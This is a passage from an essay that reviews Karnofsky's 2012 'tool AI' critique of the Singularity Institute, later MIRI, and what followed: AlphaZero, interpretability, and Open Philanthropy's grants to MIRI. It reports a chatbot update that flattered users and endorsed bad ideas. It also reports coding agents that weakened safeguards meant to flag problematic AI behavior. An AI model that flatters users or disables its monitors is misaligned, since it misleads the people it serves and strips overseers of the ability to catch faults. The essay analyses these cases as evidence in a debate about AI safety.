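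Another participant thought this good sense came from training on human language, which teaches a model what people mean by a request. Someone else warned that a model could pick up agency and deception from the same data. The cauldron story therefore looks like a poor guide to today's agents, but we can't tell from their good behavior on simple requests whether much more capable agents will behave well too.

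If "default" means what developers build when nothing stops them, Karnofsky was right for a few years and then wrong, and the people who pointed to incentives were right. But the popularity of agents shows only what people prefer to build and buy, not that a tool AGI would have been unsafe, because nobody has built one and compared it with an agent.

### Whether acting makes an AI more intelligent

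Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, which would make tools a bad choice even for users who never need an AI to act. The essay's short proof is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except report, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. This is correct if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because extra options cannot lower the best achievable score. But a designer who worries about harm cares about more than the score, and the extra options include the harmful ones.

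In most of its practical examples, the essay uses "action" very broadly. A neural network acts, in this sense, when it selects which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing, or which examples to train on. A tool could do all of these things and still end by printing a report. The harder case is a system that has to gather new data, which Karnofsky had covered in his post. He suggested giving a tool a few safe ways to fetch data and having it explain what else would be worth collecting. People could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable.

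The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Branwen differently. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks most of the intelligence comes from training large models to predict a fixed body of data. For GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, he estimated that this training took 99.9% of the computation, with a light "adapter" added to make a chatbot. Developers have since devoted far more computation to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Even if Barak's figure still held, it would provide little reassurance about safety, because Tallinn's "master" program was also a light adapter.

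### Chess without handwritten knowledge

GMAGI depended on people understanding prediction well enough to program it, and Karnofsky cited chess as a precedent. He allowed that trial and error could in theory produce a superhuman chess player, because programmers know the rules and can simulate the game. But he told Tallinn that in practice people had written the right algorithm themselves and run it on hardware that could do things they couldn't. He believed the same was true of the overwhelming majority of useful superhuman programs.

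His history was accurate. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), all strong chess programs before AlphaZero relied on search with rules of thumb specific to the game. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, scored a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, with weights tuned both manually and automatically.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described how it learns:

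1. A neural network, with random settings at first, takes in a position. It gives a probability p for each move and a number v, its estimate of the final result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss).
2. A search explores continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not tried often. It produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program plays both sides of a game this way and records the actual result, z.
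4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large settings. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second as its move probabilities approach those of the search.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

If the network estimates 0.2 for a position and the player goes on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the estimate slightly. After four hours of this training on about 5,000 specialized chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

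People wrote AlphaZero's learning procedure but did not tell it what makes a chess position good. This does not fit the pattern Karnofsky relied on, but it does not refute his argument about AGI. He said that learning general intelligence by trial and error would seem to require a perfect simulation of the entire real world. A chess program has a perfect simulation of its world, and a network that has learned chess still can't play Go well.

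Language models avoided this obstacle because developers trained them to predict huge amounts of human writing, which does not require a simulated world. Karnofsky had thought programmers would probably need to "fundamentally understand and formalize what general intelligence consists of", but they didn't. I think this was his clearest wrong prediction, and it matters because his case for safety assumed that programmers would know what was in the step that scores actions.

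AlphaZero does support Karnofsky on one point, because the finished program can run as a tool. Its search ends with a list of move probabilities, and a programmer can print that list instead of having the program play the top move. Branwen is also right that acting can help a program learn. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program for the game of Go, reached professional level after learning to predict human moves, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. But it played those games on a simulated board, so a system can learn by acting without acting in the outside world.

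### Open reasoning and honest reports

Karnofsky thought a tool AGI would give people "transparent views into the AGI's reasoning". Older chess programs came close to this. A program like Stockfish might give a position +1.0 for an extra pawn and −0.6 for an exposed king, for a total of +0.4, and a programmer could see where the total came from. AlphaZero's network returns a single number without a breakdown. To find out what it had learned about chess, Silver and colleagues studied its behavior from outside, as one would study a human player, by looking at how often it played each of 12 popular human openings during training.

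So the method that made AI more capable also made it harder to interpret, even in a program that only recommends moves. Language models can explain their answers, but the same network generates the explanation, which may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

Karnofsky's claim about honest reports was tested in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI said one likely contributor was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to reward agreement, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree with them.

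A chatbot can do this without carrying out any plan. It resembles the navigation program that chooses its display by the effect on drivers, and its behavior bears out Yudkowsky's warning about scoring answers by how happy they make the user. This does not strictly refute Karnofsky, because his tool would present its results by a fixed method that nobody had tuned to please. But he described the tool as the normal way to build software, and developers now normally train chatbots partly on people's approval.

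The episode also partly supports Karnofsky, because people noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI reversed the update. He wanted this kind of feedback instead of a theory that had to be right the first time. The feedback worked here because the flattery was obvious, but a subtler bias might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Help with the safety problem

Karnofsky expected narrower AI to overtake SI's work before anyone built an AGI. His example in the emails was a "philosopher AI", superhuman at philosophy and nothing else.

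The help has come mostly from general models, and its size is hard to measure. In the survey that EconoTimes reported, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents help a lot with research in general, which would include safety research. OpenAI also found that contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, but it linked the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so the figure is weak evidence of what AI contributed.

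Even a large contribution might not be enough, because the same agents speed up the building of more powerful AI. For example, if safety research needs 20 more years at its current pace and AGI is 15 years away, AI that doubles the speed of both would cut these to 10 and 7.5 years, and the solution would still come too late. Karnofsky's prediction requires AI to help safety research more than it helps everything else. A philosopher AI might have done that, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of a general coding agent.

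The AI agents that help with safety research also need supervision. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Karnofsky had pictured people using safe tools to work out how to build safe agents, but researchers are using agents for this work before they know how to make agents reliably safe.

### Building non-agents on purpose

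Some researchers now want to build non-agents deliberately. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the system, which he hopes could also act as a check on agents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, promotes tool AI as a policy. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, has called for legal limits on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Karnofsky had expected developers to choose tools out of ordinary caution and convenience, whereas Bengio is relying on dedicated funding and Aguirre on the law.

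## The institute's record before and after the post

Karnofsky also asked in the post whether SI was a good organization to fund, which cannot be judged from later AI systems. He wrote that he would be extremely wary of it even if he fully accepted its mission and saw nobody else pursuing it. SI was not repeating activities that had worked before, so he had to rely heavily on his impression of its competence.

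### Six complaints and SI's answers

He made six complaints, all based on public information. Muehlhauser responded to each in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012).

Karnofsky had read a very large share of SI's output without finding a clear response to any of his three main objections. Because SI wanted to raise awareness of AI risk, he counted this against its competence. Muehlhauser partly agreed. He said clear writing takes money and capable people who will accept nonprofit salaries, and he repeated Yudkowsky's excuse for the silence on tool AI. That excuse is weaker for objections 1 and 3, which concern SI's own plan.

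Karnofsky complained that SI had few endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and to Ray Kurzweil, but he knew of no public statement by either man agreeing with SI's specific views. Their talks at the Singularity Summit, SI's annual conference, suggested to him that they disagreed. Muehlhauser conceded that the complaint was generally true and said SI had not tried very hard to get endorsements. Muehlhauser was more impressed that the leading AI textbook discussed the work of researchers associated with SI, though that discussion was not an endorsement.

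Karnofsky thought SI lacked feedback loops and wanted it to test itself by producing something outsiders could recognize as impressive, perhaps a commercial product. SI's published goals were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser answered that commercial projects would distract from the mission and that forecasts about the next 30 years cannot provide quick feedback. But he admitted that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did similar work and had many peer-reviewed papers and some major awards, which weakens the excuse.

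Admirers cited the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, as proof that SI's staff were unusually rational. Karnofsky enjoyed the essays and disagreed with very little in them, but thought that writing well about a skill does not show that the writer has it. He feared that people convinced of their own superior rationality would blame their critics instead of improving their arguments. Muehlhauser replied that rationality predicts success only weakly. He also conceded that SI's staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development". The weak link between rationality and success explains why rational people might have few achievements, but it is not evidence that SI's staff were unusually rational.

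SI's goal was to make AI Friendly, but most of its time seemed to go to other things, such as LessWrong posts and rationality training. Muehlhauser said that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of altruistic mathematicians, so SI had to build a movement first. The plan is coherent, but it meant donors had little research to judge.

SI lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky thought this showed a major failure in hiring or financial controls, and he had found no satisfactory public explanation. Muehlhauser wrote that two former employees took the money, and that SI had won judgments against both for the full amount and recovered several thousand dollars. He said that at least three staff members and the treasurer now checked the accounts. Yudkowsky added in the comments that the board had reported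 the theft knowing that donors would punish SI for it. The disclosure suggests that the board was honest, but its earlier controls still look weak.

### How readers and SI reacted

Muehlhauser had conceded the complaints about SI's past competence before Karnofsky published his post, and he conceded more in the comments on it. When he became director and phoned SI's advisers, most told him that nobody from SI had ever asked them for advice. He wrote that the donor database, the expense tracking and the bookkeeping all came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

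Yudkowsky objected that the improvements required more money than SI had in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that many had cost very little, and others less than things SI had already paid for, such as apartments for its visiting fellows. The fellows program had cost about $15,000 a month, according to the notes of Karnofsky's February 2011 interview. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he could not run the organization, that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded, and that the money had kept SI going until it could hire Muehlhauser.

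One commenter, who had watched several charities grow, said that most take years to learn these lessons. Another worried that if SI had overlooked the basic books on running a nonprofit, it might also have overlooked basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a missing donor database does not make SI's technical arguments wrong, and readers can check those arguments directly.

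Many commenters admired the post, and one said SI should hire someone like Karnofsky. At least one reader with no firm opinion of SI found the post persuasive. Some commenters were unimpressed by the official response, which one described as an admission of failings and a promise to improve. Muehlhauser authorized three texts: his reply, his comment on SI's reforms, and Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI. They totaled 13,940 words, 28% of the 50,000 Karnofsky had offered to read.

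These replies presented SI as a home for experts on AI risk as a whole, which Karnofsky thought raised the standard it had to meet. If a group has one narrow task, such as working out how to design a safe utility function, donors can compare it with its rivals and hold it to agreed results. The achievements Muehlhauser had offered were the Sequences, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which had attracted mathematicians. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. He was also comparing SI with every charity that asks for donations, not just those working on AI.

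One commenter asked Karnofsky which achievements would be enough, and how likely an organization with those achievements was to appear within ten years if the Singularity Institute's donors put their money into donor-advised funds. It was a good question, because if no new group could meet the standard, the money would stay in those funds indefinitely.

### Reforms that began before the post

SI hired Louie Helm as director of development and Muehlhauser as a research fellow in September 2011, two months before Muehlhauser became director. His comment listed what had changed since September, including:

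| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|
| Very few peer-reviewed publications | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |
| No working donor database | A comprehensive one |
| Very little news about SI's work | Monthly progress reports |
| SI ignored its accountant's recommendations | SI was working with its accountant to adopt best practices |
| Too little monitoring to notice the theft in time | Three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts |

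He said the list showed only that SI was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Some reforms began even earlier. Amy Willey, whom SI hired in December 2009, started monthly board meetings in February 2010 and monthly financial reports in December 2010.

The post cannot have caused any of this. Karnofsky mentioned the new strategic plan, the monthly updates and SI's preparations to spin off its rationality training. He had raised endorsements and feedback loops in the 2011 interview, so his criticism could have had some effect before the post. But one commenter suspected that no SI leader had seen the notes before Karnofsky published them, and Muehlhauser attributed his own success to reading experts and asking people who had solved the same problems.

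### Changes that came after it

SI sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University after the 2012 event and renamed itself MIRI. In its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), MIRI told donors that most of the sale proceeds would go into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took over the rationality training. In April, MIRI (2013) wrote that it had gone from doing three things to doing only research, and that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

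MIRI's strategy post does not mention Karnofsky, although the change looks like a direct response to his complaint about mismatched activities. The post gives other reasons for it. Oxford and Cambridge had begun their own outreach, with prestige that MIRI could not match. Good strategic research was hard to buy because few people could do it, whereas mathematicians could quickly understand a well-stated problem. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours. That result came from a four-person workshop in November 2012, and MIRI expected later workshops to cost only about $5,000 each.

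Only timing connects the post to the new name, the sale of the Summit and the mathematical research. In MIRI's *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser wrote that becoming a mathematical research institute had been the goal for roughly a decade. The turn to mathematics also went against much of what Karnofsky had argued. He thought that Friendliness theory would increase the risk of extinction if it affected that risk at all. If he had persuaded MIRI, it would more likely have studied tool AI.

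The post's connection to SI's writing is firmer. In his July 2012 reply, Muehlhauser blamed some of Karnofsky's misunderstandings on a lack of clear writing by SI, and described the reply as part of the remedy. Neither that reply nor Yudkowsky's essay on tool AI would have existed in that form without the post. The post's wider effect is harder to see. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists four papers aimed at journals and four chapters in an academic book, but one of the papers is about embryo selection, and Muehlhauser already had a dozen papers in development when the post appeared. In 2013 MIRI decided to spend little on explaining its case, partly because Bostrom was about to publish *Superintelligence*.

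Muehlhauser said that he had acknowledged the management problems and begun working on them before Karnofsky published his post. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* links MIRI's better reputation with donors to his years as director. Much later, MIRI turned to policy and public communication, a change readers discussed under the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

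### Two conversations with MIRI

On October 27, 2013, seventeen months after the post, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again, along with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

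Muehlhauser said he had moved to technical research because nobody else would do it, it attracted stronger thinkers, and some strategic insights come only from trying to build a system. He did not list the 2012 post among his reasons. Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI meant to build its own AI or to publish results that others could use. Yudkowsky had little hope that safety results would help a project about to finish a dangerous AI, because he thought its builders would have to design for safety from the start.

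The participants agreed on a summary of their disagreements, which MIRI (2014) published. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply had not settled the tool question for Karnofsky, who still expected people to solve many of the hardest safety problems later, with the help of advanced "tool-style" AI. Yudkowsky thought there might not be time, and doubted that an AI could be both that helpful and safe. Amodei and Steinhardt expected the internal state of a question-answering AI to be fairly easy to examine. Yudkowsky answered that programs are often opaque at first and become partly transparent only later.

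Karnofsky and MIRI met again on January 16, 2014. A misunderstanding took up much of the first nine pages of the transcript, according to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). Karnofsky took "existential risk" to mean events that would wipe out humanity more or less at once, while the others included anything that would leave humanity far short of its potential. He now called existential risks a great opportunity for donors, with not nearly enough funding. Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before he funded work on dangers such as bioterrorism and AI. Karnofsky answered that it was less than the amount held by Good Ventures, the foundation that worked with GiveWell. Yet he said that he and MIRI still did "not see eye to eye on AI".

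### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he had gone from skeptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives a longer account of the change. He had assumed that silent experts had strong arguments against MIRI because he believed that every important topic has experts. By 2012 he guessed that those arguments were about tools and agents.

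Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message was so close to MIRI's, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. But the book won wide praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use an argument like his tool AI objection. Reports from a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, organized by the Future of Life Institute, convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

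To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose he had been 80% sure that experts had a strong rebuttal. Suppose the book had a 70% chance of drawing it out if they did, and a 10% chance of drawing out something he mistook for one if they didn't. When none appears, his confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 57%. If the conference is an equally good and independent test, the lack of a rebuttal there lowers it to about 31%. But this concerns only whether experts had a rebuttal. An argument can be correct even if no expert has thought of it, so their silence is weak evidence against tool AI.

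His other reason was that he had learned more about reinforcement learning and about deep learning, which trains large neural networks. He now thought that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that both methods made it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers. He had recognized these possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He did not give up on tools in 2016, but said he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

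Karnofsky also wrote that MIRI had improved its operations, especially by becoming more focused, but he listed this among the less important reasons for his change of view. He now thought that no academic field specialized in risks from AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

Records from the time support parts of this account. Open Philanthropy's notes show that it interviewed three senior computer scientists, including Russell, between February and April 2014, and that it wanted to know why mainstream researchers had paid so little attention. The 2012 post matches it less closely, because Karnofsky treated the lack of endorsements mainly as a sign that SI had argued badly and said little about experts with unspoken rebuttals. He may have remembered his earlier thinking as more orderly than it was.

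Karnofsky also had a public decision to explain, since MIRI announced a grant from Open Philanthropy on the day he published. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, and he called the change in his social circle a relatively minor factor in changing his views, though it is hard for anyone to judge such an influence on themselves. To his credit, he wrote that he had no good way to assess how much he had been at fault, and that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones.

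### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

MIRI (2016) called the $500,000 grant the largest it had ever received. Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI’s research", after arranging reviews of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)* (2016), its technical advisers saw less potential in MIRI's main research program than in other approaches, and agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. In MIRI's favor, Open Philanthropy cited the institute's early account of the problem of giving AI the right values and the chance that its research would improve.

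More grants followed:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | General support for one year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support for three years |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Stipends from Open Philanthropy for programmers moving into AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support from Open Philanthropy for two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support |

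Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that it had kept its first grant small because it was not convinced by MIRI's approach, found the quality of the work hard to judge, and worried that a large sum would signal too strong an endorsement. The 2020 grant was 15 times the size of the first, though Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. A committee set the 2020 amount by combining its members' judgments, so the amount is weak evidence of Karnofsky's own opinion of MIRI.

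The five grants total $14,756,250. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy at $14,758,050, the most of any supporter who has given since 2015. Jaan Tallinn, who tried in 2011 to persuade Karnofsky that SI's work was valuable, is fourth with $1,085,447.
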